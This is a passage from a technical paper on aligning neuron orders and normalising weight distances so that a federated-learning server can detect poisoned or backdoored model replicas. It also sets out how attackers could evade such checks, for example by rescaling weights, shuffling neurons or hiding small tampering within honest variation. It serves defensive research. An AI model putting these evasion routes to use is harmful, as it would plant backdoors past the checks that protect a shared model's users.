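Here $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the networks' weights, $\pi$ reorders all the hidden layers, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on training data. Gradient descent cannot adjust a permutation directly, so Ainsworth and colleagues adjust an ordinary weight vector. At each step they find the reordering of $\theta_b$ nearest to this vector, compute the loss with that reordering, and use its gradient to update the vector. *Model Merging* (2026) rates this as the best of the three *Git Re-Basin* methods for merging, though it requires an extra training phase.

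| Method | What it minimises | Data needed | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight matching, layer by layer | Weight distance | None | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Weight matching with Sinkhorn's algorithm | Weight distance | None | Up to 1,000 gradient steps in the tests by Ito and colleagues |
| Activation matching | Difference between activations | A sample of inputs | One pass over the inputs, then one assignment problem per layer |
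| Optimal-transport fusion | Cost of pairing neurons, with splits allowed | None, or inputs for the activation version | One pass through the layers |
| Straight-through estimator | Loss of the averaged network | Labelled training examples | A training run |

The two forms of weight matching are the natural choice for a server without training data. The straight-through estimator would be a poor choice even with data, because Ito and colleagues found that it changed the weight distance by at most 0.1% on two image classifiers, although the averaged networks worked well.

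### Matching more than two replicas

The simplest way to handle many replicas is to pick one as a reference and match the others to it. Ten replicas then need nine matchings, compared with 45 if the server matches every pair. At 33 seconds per ResNet50 pair, all 45 take a manageable 25 minutes. With 1,000 replicas, matching to a reference takes about nine hours on one processor, while matching every pair takes about 190 days.

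However, matching every replica to one reference makes the comparison uneven. The server minimises each replica's distance to the reference, but it matches the other replicas to one another only indirectly. Ito and colleagues tested this with three ResNet20 networks, matching $b$ and $c$ to $a$ and then averaging each pair. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points when they averaged $a$ with $b$ or $c$, and by 7 when they averaged $b$ with $c$. With the straight-through estimator, it fell by about 14 or 15 points for the pairs that included $a$ and by 34 for $b$ with $c$. They measured accuracy rather than distance, but we should expect distances to be uneven in the same way.

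A poisoned reference could benefit from being matched directly to every other replica. Suppose ten replicas have independent initialisations and are equally far apart before matching. If direct matching removes 7% of the distance and indirect matching removes nothing, the reference's average distance to the others is 0.93 of the raw distance, while every other replica's average is 0.99. A rule that selects the most central replica would choose the reference, whether or not it was poisoned. An attacker could also submit a reference whose neurons resemble no other replica's. The honest replicas' neurons would then be put in nearly arbitrary orders, which could increase the distances between those replicas. Both effects are inferences from how matching works, not experimental results. The server could reduce them by choosing the reference itself, for example a model it trained, or by repeating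 the test with several references.

Matching every pair separately removes the favoured position, but the matches can contradict one another. Neuron 1 of network $A$ may match neuron 5 of $B$, which matches neuron 9 of $C$, which matches neuron 2 of $A$. Crisostomi and colleagues measured this on three networks by applying the pairwise permutations from $A$ to $B$ to $C$ and back to $A$. With Ainsworth and colleagues' method, the resulting network was 41.07 away from the original, although it computed the same function. Starting from $B$ or $C$ gave 41.18 and 41.19. Even for two networks, the permutation from $A$ to $B$ was not always the reverse of the one from $B$ to $A$.

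Contradictory permutations are acceptable if the detector needs only a table of pairwise distances. Reordering both networks in the same way leaves the distance between them unchanged, so exact aligned distances still obey the triangle inequality even when the permutations disagree. Approximate matching can cause small violations. But many defences compute an entry-by-entry average or median of the replicas and look for replicas far from it, which requires every replica to have its neurons in one common order.

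Cycle-consistent matching provides one. Crisostomi and colleagues give each replica a single permutation per layer that relates it to a shared order, which they call the universe. The match from $B$ to $A$ is then $P^A(P^B)^\top$, which takes $B$ to the universe and from there to $A$. Going round the circle gives

$$P^A(P^C)^\top \; P^C(P^B)^\top \; P^B(P^A)^\top = I$$

because each permutation meets its own inverse. The server finds all the permutations together by maximising the total similarity over every pair of replicas, again with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. The round-trip distance is zero by construction.

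The common order also helped with merging. Crisostomi and colleagues averaged five ResNets trained from different initialisations on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The averaged network was 69% accurate on test images, compared with 50% for an earlier multi-network method. Both results used a correction to the averaged network's activations. Averaging without matching gave 10%, which is no better than guessing.

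A poisoned replica still influences the common order, even though no replica is the reference here. With ten replicas, it appears in nine of the 45 pairs. An attacker can increase its influence by enlarging its weights, because the similarities are not divided by the size of the weights. Multiplying all its weights by ten makes its nine pairs count ten times as much, so together they count as 90 pairs, against 36 for the pairs without it. Scaling every replica to the same norm before matching would prevent this.

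### Low loss barriers between distant networks

Researchers developed most of these methods to study whether separately trained networks are really different solutions. They test this with the loss barrier, which is the largest rise in loss on the straight line between two sets of weights:

$$B(\theta_a,\theta_b) = \max_{0\le\lambda\le1} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\lambda\theta_a + (1-\lambda)\theta_b\big) - \lambda\mathcal{L}(\theta_a) - (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}(\theta_b)\Big]$$

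If the barrier is near zero, every weighted average of the two networks' weights works about as well as the networks themselves. When McMahan and colleagues averaged digit-reading networks with different initialisations, they got a bad model, so the barrier between those networks was not near zero.

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that neuron order causes these barriers, and that most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (taking small steps on batches of data) can be reordered so that no barrier remains between them. Ainsworth and colleagues supplied some of the best evidence for this. After matching, they found no barrier between digit-reading networks trained from different initialisations, or between sufficiently wide ResNet20s trained on CIFAR-10. Narrower networks still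 had a barrier, and for ResNet50 on ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. They point out that a remaining barrier can't refute the conjecture, because nobody can check all the permutations.

The conjecture covers only networks found by ordinary training. Ainsworth and colleagues built two tiny classifiers by hand for which no reordering removes the barrier. Each has two hidden layers of two neurons and checks whether one input is negative and the other positive, but the two networks make these checks in opposite layers. Their outputs are identical for all the inputs in the task, which run from −1 to 1. Each network has a norm of about 2.83. The four possible orders give distances of 4.47, 3.74, 3.16 and 2, so even the best matching leaves the networks 2 apart. Two networks can therefore have a positive aligned distance and still behave identically on the task.

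Ito and colleagues measured the distance between trained networks and found that matching can remove the barrier between two of them without bringing their weights close together. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed, and repeated each test five times. The small networks had three hidden layers of 512 neurons and learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). For CIFAR-10, they used VGG11 at four times its usual width and ResNet20 at sixteen times, because wide networks are easier to join.

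| Data and network | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Rise in loss at the midpoint after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 0.167 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | −0.183 |
| MNIST, small network | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | −0.033 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 174.2 | 126.8 | 27.2% | about 3.7 |

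A negative number in the last column means the averaged network had a lower loss than the originals. The ImageNet reduction and rise in loss are calculated from the distances and losses that Ito and colleagues report.

Networks with a larger reduction in distance did not necessarily have a lower barrier. ResNet50 had the largest reduction but by far the highest barrier, and averaging the two networks reduced accuracy from 76% to 40%. VGG11 had the smallest reduction and almost no barrier. Ito and colleagues also tried to predict the barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss around each network, which works only if the networks are close. For VGG11, this method predicted a barrier of 2.96, more than 80 times the actual value.

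Nobody can rule out that a better algorithm would remove much more of the distance, since the problem is NP-hard. Weight matching probably missed the best order for at least some of the VGG11 pairs, because activation matching left them slightly closer, at 742.3 against 746.5, even though it does not minimise weight distance. But these two quite different methods ended up within 1% of each other on VGG11, and activation matching did worse on the other three networks in the same comparison, with reductions of 5.5% to 15.4%. These results make a large further reduction less likely.

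Part of the reduction in distance may not reflect shared structure. The search chooses the best of an enormous number of neuron orders, so it would bring even two networks with random weights slightly closer.

### Why most of the distance remains

Ito and colleagues explain the result with singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

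Each part measures how much of the input lies in the direction $v_i$, multiplies that amount by the singular value $s_i$, and outputs the result in the direction $u_i$. Because every $u_i$ and $v_i$ has length one, parts with larger singular values have more effect on inputs of a given size.

When Ito and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds, the singular values in the hidden layers were almost the same in all ten, but the directions were different. Reordering neurons rearranges the entries of $u_i$ and $v_i$ and leaves $s_i$ alone. Matching is therefore an attempt to line up the directions. In these terms, the quantity it maximises is

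$$\sum_{\ell,i,j} s_{\ell,i}^a\, s_{\ell,j}^b \,\big(u_{\ell,i}^a \cdot P_\ell u_{\ell,j}^b\big)\big(v_{\ell,i}^a \cdot P_{\ell-1} v_{\ell,j}^b\big)$$

Pairs of large singular values have the most weight in this sum, so the best permutation mainly aligns the strongest directions. It can't align every direction, because a permutation only reorders the entries of a vector, and the same reordering applies to all directions in the layer.

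The measurements fit this account. The directions in two unmatched networks scored almost 0 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Matching raised the score, more so for directions whose singular value was at least 0.3 times the largest, but VGG11 and ResNet20 still reached only about 0.2.

Partial agreement can be enough for the averaged network to work, because the inputs to a hidden layer aren't spread evenly over all directions. In the networks trained on the smaller datasets, they lay mostly along the directions with large singular values. Ito and colleagues give a toy example of two 3 × 3 matrices that share their strongest direction and differ in the rest. The matrices are 1.24 apart, about three quarters of the norm of either one, but they give practically the same output for any input along the shared direction. In ResNet50, the inputs did not reliably lie mostly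 along the strong directions, which may be why its barrier remained high.

Ito and colleagues found that in wider networks, a smaller share of the directions matters. Matching aligns those directions better as width increases, but alignment over all directions gets worse. We should therefore expect wide networks to be easy to merge after matching but still far apart in weight distance.

Matching can give a detector only limited help. Suppose nine VGG11 replicas started from the same weights and lie close together, while the tenth is honest but started from its own random weights. Matching would reduce the tenth replica's distance to the others from about 800 to about 750, and it would still be the obvious outlier.

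If all ten replicas have independent initialisations, tampering is hard to detect from weight distance. Suppose two honest replicas are 746.5 apart after matching, and an attacker then moves one of them by 50, perpendicular to the difference between them. The new distance is $\sqrt{746.5^2 + 50^2} \approx 748.2$, an increase of less than 2. The aligned distance between honest VGG11 networks varied across trials with a standard deviation of about 20, so a threshold on the distance would not reveal this change.

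### Matching leaves a backdoor intact

Matching can neither remove a backdoor nor introduce one, because reordering neurons leaves every output unchanged. A poisoned replica that gives the attacker's label to 95% of triggered images does so for the same images after matching. The server can therefore compare the rearranged replicas without destroying evidence, but if it then averages them, it includes the backdoor in the average.

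Permutations can still help to remove a backdoor when they are combined with further training. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, start with a model that may contain a backdoor and a small set of clean examples, and proceed as follows:

1. They copy the model and reorder the copy's neurons to make its activations as different as possible from the original's. This is activation matching in reverse. The copy is still exactly as backdoored as the original.
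2. They train a curve through weight space between the original and the copy. The two ends stay fixed, and training on clean examples adjusts only the bend in the middle. They then take the model 40% of the way along the curve. Clean training keeps the loss on normal images down, but nothing preserves the backdoor between the two ends, so it weakens. Some ordinary accuracy is lost as well.
3. To recover the accuracy, they match this new model to the original in the usual way, train a second curve between the two, and again take the point 40% of the way along.
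4. They fine-tune the result slightly and repeat the process, for three rounds in total.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. With 5% of the clean training data available, the repair brought this rate below 15%, the threshold that Peng and colleagues set for success, in all their tests on ordinary image classifiers. These are some of the results:

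| Data and attack | Poisoned share of training data | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 5% | 88.74 | 1.90 | 92.64 | 89.19 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 1% | 94.88 | 12.46 | 93.76 | 91.12 |
| ImageNet100, BadNets | 0.5% | 99.78 | 0.22 | 84.30 | 80.20 |
| ImageNet100, Blended | 1% | 98.04 | 6.35 | 84.90 | 75.88 |

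An older repair method also trains a curve on clean data, but it connects the model to a slightly fine-tuned version of itself, without reordering the neurons. On CIFAR-10, it left the success rate of the Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, at 93.10%. The comparison suggests that the permuted copy matters because it is far from the original in weight space. A curve between two nearby backdoored models can keep the backdoor along its whole length.

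Peng and colleagues designed the method to repair a model, not to detect a poisoned one. It doesn't compare replicas or identify which is suspicious. It can lower accuracy, by as much as nine percentage points in the last row of the table. It also needs clean training examples, which a federated server usually doesn't have.

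## Do federated replicas really end up with different neuron orders?

A server needs to match neurons only if the replicas list them in different orders, and whether they do depends mostly on how training began. Participants who draw their own random weights end up with unrelated orders. When everyone starts from the same weights, neuron 5 begins as the same neuron in every replica. There is only weak evidence that ordinary local training then moves many neurons out of place, although several well-known papers on federated learning claim it does and later work has repeated the claim.

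### Where the order comes from

In federated averaging, all participants start each round from the same global model. If local training did reorder some neurons, the mismatch would therefore last only one round. Models from different organisations can also share a starting point without a server, for example if each organisation fine-tuned the same public model.

Nothing fixes the neuron order when participants train from scratch and merge their finished models in a single round, when peers exchange models that each began from private random weights, or when an auditor compares models from unrelated developers. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks*, Yurochkin, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) designed a method for merging what they call legacy models. Only the weights of these models are available, because their owners have lost the training data or cannot share it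 under privacy law.

One study averaged networks after a single round of training, starting them all from the same random weights. Averaging without this shared start did significantly worse than every other method compared. McMahan and colleagues had found the same contrast between shared and separate starts with pairs of digit-reading networks. Averaging works only if the weights at each position do roughly the same job, so both results suggest that a shared start keeps most neurons in place. A few neurons may still have moved, since both experiments measured how well the averaged network worked, not the order of its neurons.

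### The claim that local training scrambles neurons

Yurochkin and colleagues proposed probabilistic federated neural matching (PFNM), which treats each hidden neuron as a vector of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. The server keeps a list of global neurons and assigns each neuron in a replica to a similar one on the list. If none is close enough, the server adds a new entry, with a penalty for making the list longer. It then averages the neurons assigned to each entry.

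Yurochkin and colleagues justify this by saying that a neuron in one network is unlikely to correspond to the neuron with the same index in another. That is true of legacy models. They also tested PFNM over many rounds with 25 participants, and it needed fewer rounds than federated averaging to reach a given accuracy. But this result does not show that the neurons of participants with a shared start had changed places. PFNM can produce a merged network with more neurons than any replica, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of matching from that of a larger network.

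Wang, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging*, extended the idea to deeper networks with their method, FedMA. They suppose that a task has one optimal set of weights and that two participants with similar data both find it, each in its own neuron order. If this were literally true, matching would reduce the distance between the two replicas to zero. Ito and colleagues found that matching removed at most 27% of the distance between networks with independent initialisations, so reordering explains only a small part of the difference between such networks.

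Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two participants' image classifiers. Filter 0 in one network and filter 23 in the other both respond to the position of a horse's legs, but plain averaging combines filter 0 with filter 0, which spoils the leg detector. They write in their appendix that they ran federated averaging without a shared initialisation, to imitate merging models that participants had already trained. If the pictured filters come from the same set-up, their positions were unrelated before training began, so the example can't be used to tell whether training moved them.

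They also varied the length of local training from 10 to 150 passes over the data. More passes helped FedMA and eventually hurt federated averaging. Neurons gradually moving out of order could explain this, but so could replicas drifting apart with every neuron in its original position. Unlike federated averaging, FedMA also freezes the merged network one layer at a time and has participants retrain the layers above, so matching isn't the only difference between the two methods.

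Yu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Fed2*, come closer to testing the claim. They argue that even if all participants learned the same weight values, separate local training could put them in different positions. As evidence, they compare neurons across ten participants that trained an image classifier with federated averaging. For each neuron and each class $c$ of image, they compute

$$p_c = \sum_b A(x_{c,b})\,\frac{\partial Z_c}{\partial A(x_{c,b})}$$

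Here $A(x_{c,b})$ is the neuron's activation on image $b$ of class $c$, and the derivative is how much the network's score $Z_c$ for that class changes with the activation. They coloured each neuron by the class with the highest $p_c$. Neurons in the same position often had different colours in different replicas.

The colours are a crude measure, though, because a neuron that scores 0.50 for cats and 0.49 for dogs can change colour after a tiny change in its weights. A larger change in colour shows that the neuron's role has changed, but to show a permutation, Yu and colleagues would also have to find another neuron that took over its old role.

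This last possibility matters for a detector because participants with different data may learn features that have no counterpart elsewhere. FedMA allows for this in the same way as PFNM. In an experiment with 16 participants, each local model had 32 filters in its first layer and the merged model had 47, so two participants could have had as few as 17 filters in common. These numbers depend on how readily the method adds a filter. If a server matches neurons one to one, it has to pair the leftover filters with poor partners, and two honest replicas remain far apart even after the best matching.

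### Why drifting weights are not evidence of reordering

Han and colleagues cite PFNM and FedMA for the claim that neurons can change places during federated training. They argue that this is plausible because, in their drift experiment, the weights of five ResNet-18 classifiers moved apart on CIFAR-10 while the networks' internal responses barely changed.

Reordering neurons would produce this pattern, but so would many other changes, such as rescaling. If training scales the first neuron of the earlier two-neuron network by 1.1, the weights move by about 0.31 and the function stays the same. Matching would not reduce this distance, because the neurons are still in their original order. Weights can also move in directions that affect the output only for inputs unlike any in the data.

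Their functional measure can't distinguish reordering from some other changes. For each network, they made a table of the distances between the test images' activations in a layer, and then compared the tables. Reordering the neurons leaves the table unchanged, but so does rotating the whole set of activations or shifting them all by the same amount.

Han and colleagues did not match the networks after each epoch (one pass over the data), so they could not separate the explanations. If reordering caused the drift, the distance after matching would stay nearly flat while the raw distance grew. If the neurons drifted without changing places, both distances would grow together.

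### How many neurons move?

In 2022, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Position-Aware Neurons*, pointed out that the papers on PFNM, FedMA and Fed2 asserted that neurons become misaligned under non-IID data without showing it or measuring how much. They made an indirect estimate:

1. Train with federated averaging on data split almost evenly among participants, then again on data split very unevenly, and record the accuracy of both global models.
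2. Repeat the run on evenly split data, but deliberately shuffle some of the neurons in participants' models during local training.
3. Increase the shuffling until accuracy falls to the level of the run on unevenly split data.
4. Calculate what share of neurons the shuffling moved.

For CIFAR-10, about 3.8% of the neurons in each participant's model would have to be shuffled to explain the whole loss of accuracy under non-IID data. Uneven data harm averaging in other ways too, since each participant's weights move towards whatever suits its own classes. If these other effects account for some of the loss, the real share of shuffled neurons is probably below 3.8%.

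Even a share this small would affect a distance test. If a layer's neurons have equal norms and unrelated weights, moving 3.8% of them changes the layer's weights by $\sqrt{2 \times 0.038} \approx 0.28$ times their norm, which could easily exceed the change from a round of training.

Li, Xu and colleagues also made the closest thing to a direct measurement of reordering after a shared start. They trained a global model for 20 rounds with ten participants, then let one participant train it for up to 20 more epochs. They used activation matching on 500 test images to compare the model before and after this extra training, and counted the neurons matched to their own old positions.

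The count is hard to interpret. According to the paper, it is only approximate, and a value such as 0.062 does not represent the actual permutation during training. Taken literally, 0.062 would mean that 94% of the neurons had moved, which is hard to reconcile with 3.8%, although the two experiments used different settings. One likely reason is that many neurons are nearly interchangeable on a small set of images. If 20 neurons output zero for all 500 images, the algorithm can pair them in any order equally well, so almost all of them may appear to have moved.

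A server should therefore measure how much matching neurons reduces the weight distance between models, rather than how many neurons it reorders. Nobody appears to have published this reduction for federated replicas across a range of local training lengths and degrees of non-IID data. The available results come from the two extremes of long separate training and short runs.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Training-time Neuron Alignment through Permutation Subspace for Improving Linear Mode Connectivity*, trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights but with different batch orders. For networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, the average of a pair was 31.9% accurate before weight matching and 44.7% after. For ResNet20, matching raised the average's accuracy from 36.1% to 53.7%. Matching changes the average only if it reorders neurons, so it must have reordered some in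 both cases. I think this is the best evidence against the view that a shared start makes matching unnecessary. However, the researchers measured accuracy, so we don't know whether matching removed 1% of the distance between the networks or 20%.

At the other extreme, *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) found that matching neurons barely changed the distances after short training runs from the same starting weights.

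Reordering probably depends on the stage of training as well as its length. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. In a federation, only the first rounds start from nearly random weights. Later rounds start from a partly trained global model, so I expect less reordering in them, provided that participants train for only a few epochs per round.

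### Holding neurons in place during training

Some methods try to prevent reordering so that nobody has to undo it. Li, Xu and colleagues give each neuron a fixed number $e_j$ that depends on its position $j$ in a layer of $J$ neurons, and multiply the neuron's total by it before applying the activation function:

$$h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j z_j), \qquad e_j = 1 + 0.1\sin(2\pi j/J)$$

Position-aware neurons have their outputs multiplied by numbers tied to their positions, with the same numbers used for every participant. Swapping two neurons therefore changes the network's output, which discourages reordering during training. In a CIFAR-10 test with 16 participants, position-aware neurons raised the accuracy of federated averaging from 86.83% to 88.49%. They also reduced the distance between participants' weights, which should help a detector. These results don't prove that ordinary neurons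 had been changing places, because using the same multipliers everywhere also makes participants' gradients more alike.

Position-aware neurons still allow networks with different neuron orders to compute the same function. A ReLU neuron that moves from position $j$ to position $k$ behaves exactly as before if its incoming weights and bias are also multiplied by $e_j/e_k$. Because the numbers $e_j$ lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the resulting copy has weights only slightly different from those of a plain reordering, and it is distant from the original. Participants with independent initialisations can arrive at such copies. When Li, Xu and colleagues merged two separately initialised networks, they still used a matching method, and position-aware neurons improved the result only slightly.

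Li, Li and colleagues instead have every participant freeze the same randomly selected weights at their shared starting values and train the rest. For the networks with two hidden layers, this raised the accuracy of the plain average from 31.9% to 43.7%. Matching then added 4.8 percentage points, compared with 12.8 without freezing. For their convolutional network on CIFAR-10, freezing 40% to 60% of the weights did not reduce the accuracy of the individual models, but freezing too many did.

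Frozen weights could also be useful to a detector, although Li, Li and colleagues did not design them for this. The server knows their values, so it can use them to check whether a neuron is still in its original position. A replica whose frozen weights have changed was not trained according to the rules, whatever the reason. The federated version of the method freezes different weights each round, so the server could repeat the check on different parts of the network. The check would miss an attacker who leaves the frozen weights unchanged.

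### When to match before measuring

A server should match neurons across replicas that were initialised independently, because otherwise the raw distances between them depend on arbitrary neuron orders. It should do the same when the initialisation is unknown. If the replicas share an initialisation, matching is most likely to help when participants train for many epochs, start from nearly random weights, or have very different data.

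For short rounds, a server can sometimes prove that matching would change nothing. Let $g$ be the smallest distance between the incoming weights (including biases) of any two neurons in the same hidden layer of the global model $w_t$. If replicas $a$ and $b$ have updates $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$, and

$$\lVert \Delta_a \rVert + \lVert \Delta_b \rVert < \frac{g}{\sqrt2}$$

then no reordering of neurons can bring the replicas closer together. The reasoning is as follows:

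1. The distance between the replicas as they stand is at most $\lVert \Delta_a \rVert + \lVert \Delta_b \rVert$, which is below $g/\sqrt2$.
2. Any reordering moves at least two neurons. In the first layer that it affects, the inputs keep their order, so each moved neuron's incoming weights land at least $g$ from where they were. Reordering the global model therefore moves it by at least $\sqrt2\,g$.
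3. The updates can make up for less than $g/\sqrt2$ of that, which leaves the reordered replica more than $\sqrt2\,g - g/\sqrt2 = g/\sqrt2$ from the other one.

For example, if two replicas have each moved by a distance of 1, the server can skip matching whenever $g$ is greater than about 2.83. The condition is strict because it covers the worst case, in which all the movement went into swapping the two most similar neurons. Replicas that fail it may still have every neuron in place.

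In that case the server can match a few replicas to the global model and compare their distances from it before and after matching. If the distances barely change, matching the rest wastes computation. Matching all pairs of ten ResNet50 replicas takes about 25 minutes per round by the earlier estimate, or 17 days over 1,000 rounds.

Matching can also hide an attack when replicas share a starting point. Suppose a participant trains honestly and then shuffles its neurons before returning the replica. The replica still works perfectly on its own. Its raw distance would expose it, but after matching it looks like all the others. Federated averaging combines weights by position, so the shuffled replica damages the global model. In the shuffling experiment by Li, Xu and colleagues, accuracy fell when participants' neurons were out of order. A server that matches before measuring should therefore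 average the rearranged replica, not the one it received.

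## What should the remaining distance be divided by?

After matching neurons, a server has a distance such as 0.3 or 661, which it cannot interpret without something to compare it with. The distance depends on how each neuron happens to be scaled, how large the network is, which layers hold most of the weights, and how far apart honest replicas normally are. Each of these causes a different error and needs its own correction. Even with all four corrections, an honest replica with an independent initialisation can score far higher than a tampered one with a shared initialisation.

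### Put every neuron on the same scale

Rescaling a ReLU neuron can move the weights any distance without changing the function, so the server should remove differences in scale before it measures anything. Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, do this by giving each hidden neuron incoming weights of norm 1. For a neuron with incoming weights $w_k$, bias $b_k$ and outgoing weights $v_k$, the replacements are

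$$w_k \to \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert}, \qquad b_k \to \frac{b_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert}, \qquad v_k \to \lVert w_k\rVert\, v_k$$

The procedure starts at the first hidden layer and works upwards, because changing one layer's outgoing weights changes the next layer's incoming weights.

In the two-neuron network whose first neuron was scaled by 1,000, that neuron's incoming weights $(3000, 0)$ become $(1, 0)$ and its outgoing weight goes from 0.001 to 3. The original network ends up with the same values, so the distance between the two falls from 2,997 to zero. The network with one weight lowered from 2 to 1 is still 1 away from the original, as it should be.

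Scaling first also prevents the matching error described earlier, in which one large outgoing weight made the server swap two neurons that were already in the right place. After scaling, the correct pairing has a total similarity of 15 and the wrong one has 12. Pittorino and colleagues therefore normalise before they align, but *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) lists the steps in the opposite order. In this example, aligning first would keep the wrong swap and leave two identical networks about 2.4 apart.

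There are some complications:

- **The last layer.** Pittorino and colleagues also scale the whole last layer to a fixed norm, because multiplying every class score by the same positive number leaves the top class unchanged. It does change the model's confidence, though, and an inflated last layer would distort a federated average. A detector should leave that layer alone.
- **Batch normalisation.** Here the size of the incoming weights has no effect on the output, so the server can divide them by their norm without enlarging the outgoing weights (it has to adjust the stored mean and variance to match). The ReLU freedom now lies in the gain and shift that follow. The server divides that pair by its norm and multiplies the outgoing weights by the same number.
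- **Nearly dead neurons.** Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of norm 0.001 and outgoing weights of norm 1, so it contributes almost nothing. Its incoming weights may point in unrelated directions in two honest replicas. Scaling them to norm 1 then adds about 1.4 to the distance, as much as replacing the incoming weights of a useful neuron.

*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) offers two ways to remove scaling after training, one that fixes each neuron's norm and one that solves an optimisation problem. A natural choice of problem is to minimise the size of the weights without changing the function. For a single hidden layer, the solution gives each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights the same norm, $\sqrt{\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$. The nearly dead neuron's incoming and outgoing weights then each have a norm of about 0.03, and the neuron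 can add no more than 0.09 to the distance.

As with neuron order, a server that corrects a replica's scale before judging it should also average the corrected version. Otherwise, a participant could return a heavily rescaled replica that passes the test but still spoils the average. If everyone started from the same global model, the server can rescale each neuron to the norm it had in that model instead of to 1.

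### Divide by the size of the weights or the update

If two replicas differ by the same amount in every weight, the distance between them doubles when the network has four times as many weights. Dividing by a norm corrects for this. With $d_{ij}$ as the aligned distance between replicas $i$ and $j$, the server can compute either

$$r^{w}_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{\mathrm{median}_k \lVert w_k\rVert} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r^{\Delta}_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{\mathrm{median}_k \lVert \Delta_k\rVert}$$

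As with cosine distance, the choice of divisor matters because a replica is mostly the global model it started from. If the weights have norm 100 and updates have norm 1, two replicas that differ by the length of a full update are 1% apart relative to the weights and 100% apart relative to the update. An attacker who reverses an honest update produces a replica at distance 2 from the honest one, which is 2% of the weight norm. Even a seemingly strict limit of 5% of the weight norm would accept either difference.

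Dividing every distance by the same number doesn't change which replica is farthest from the rest. Dividing by the weight norm hides a signal only when the server compares the result with a fixed limit or adds it to other evidence measured on a larger scale.

Dividing each distance by the median norm of all the updates exposes exaggerated updates better than dividing by the average norm of the two replicas being compared. By the triangle inequality, a distance divided by that average can never exceed 2. An attacker who multiplies an honest update by 10 gets a ratio of 1.64, and one who multiplies it by 1,000 gets 1.996. With the median norm as the divisor, the same two attacks score 9 and 999.

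The median norm is also useful as a cap. The defence in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) filters updates mainly by direction, which can miss an update that is too large. It therefore shrinks any remaining update whose norm is above the median. Filtering first makes it more likely that benign updates determine the median.

If replicas are initialised independently, their updates start from different points, so the weight norm is the better divisor. The weight norm is meaningful only once the neurons are on a common scale. With unit scaling, the incoming weights of a layer with $h$ neurons always have norm $\sqrt h$, so the scaling already does much of what dividing by the norm would do.

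### Score each layer separately

A single distance for the whole network mostly reflects the layers with the most weights or the largest changes. In the digit-reading network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, the first layer has 157,000 parameters, the second 40,200 and the last 2,010. If honest replicas typically differ by the same amount in every parameter, and an attacker triples the differences in the last layer, the whole-network distance rises by 4%.

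The server can avoid this by measuring each layer $\ell$ separately and dividing by what is typical for that layer:

$$x_{i,\ell} = \frac{d_{i,\ell}}{\mathrm{median}_j\, d_{j,\ell}}$$

Here $d_{i,\ell}$ is replica $i$'s median distance from the other replicas in layer $\ell$. The altered last layer now scores 3, while the others score 1.

In practice, layers change by different amounts. Han and colleagues trained an image classifier with 20 participants on non-IID data and found that, after 100 rounds, the updates varied much more in the early blocks of the network than in the final ones. Their defence compares activations instead of weights. It puts the layers on a common scale with min-max normalisation, $(x - \min)/(\max - \min)$, and then averages them. This stops one layer from dominating, but it discards how unusual the farthest replica is, because that replica scores 1 in a layer whether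 it is 1% farther out than the rest or a hundred times as far.

How the server combines the layers' scores also determines which attacks it can detect. In the digit-reading example, the layer scores 1, 1 and 3 have a median of 1, which hides the attack, and a maximum of 3, which reveals it. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) uses something close to the maximum. It computes 22 features of each update, including the norms of particular layers, and sorts them into five families. It then averages the two most abnormal scores in each family and keeps the highest of the five averages. *FedLNS* (2026), a defence for language models, uses only the normalisation layers and takes the median deviation over all their coordinates. A few odd values in an honest replica have little effect on the median, but an attacker who changes fewer than half of the coordinates can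 also leave it almost unchanged.

*FedSurrogate* defines critical layers as those where participants diverge unusually. Focusing on these layers can keep irrelevant ones from diluting the evidence, but an attack spread thinly over the whole network may not make any single layer stand out.

### Compare with the spread among honest replicas

A relative distance of 0.04 is alarming if honest replicas are always between 0.02 and 0.024, and unremarkable if they range from 0.01 to 0.06. The server therefore has to estimate the honest spread without knowing which replicas are honest. Let $x_i$ be replica $i$'s normalised distance from the others. The usual method measures how far $x_i$ is from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (MAD):

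$$m = \mathrm{median}_j\, x_j, \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}_j\, |x_j - m|, \qquad z_i = \frac{x_i - m}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

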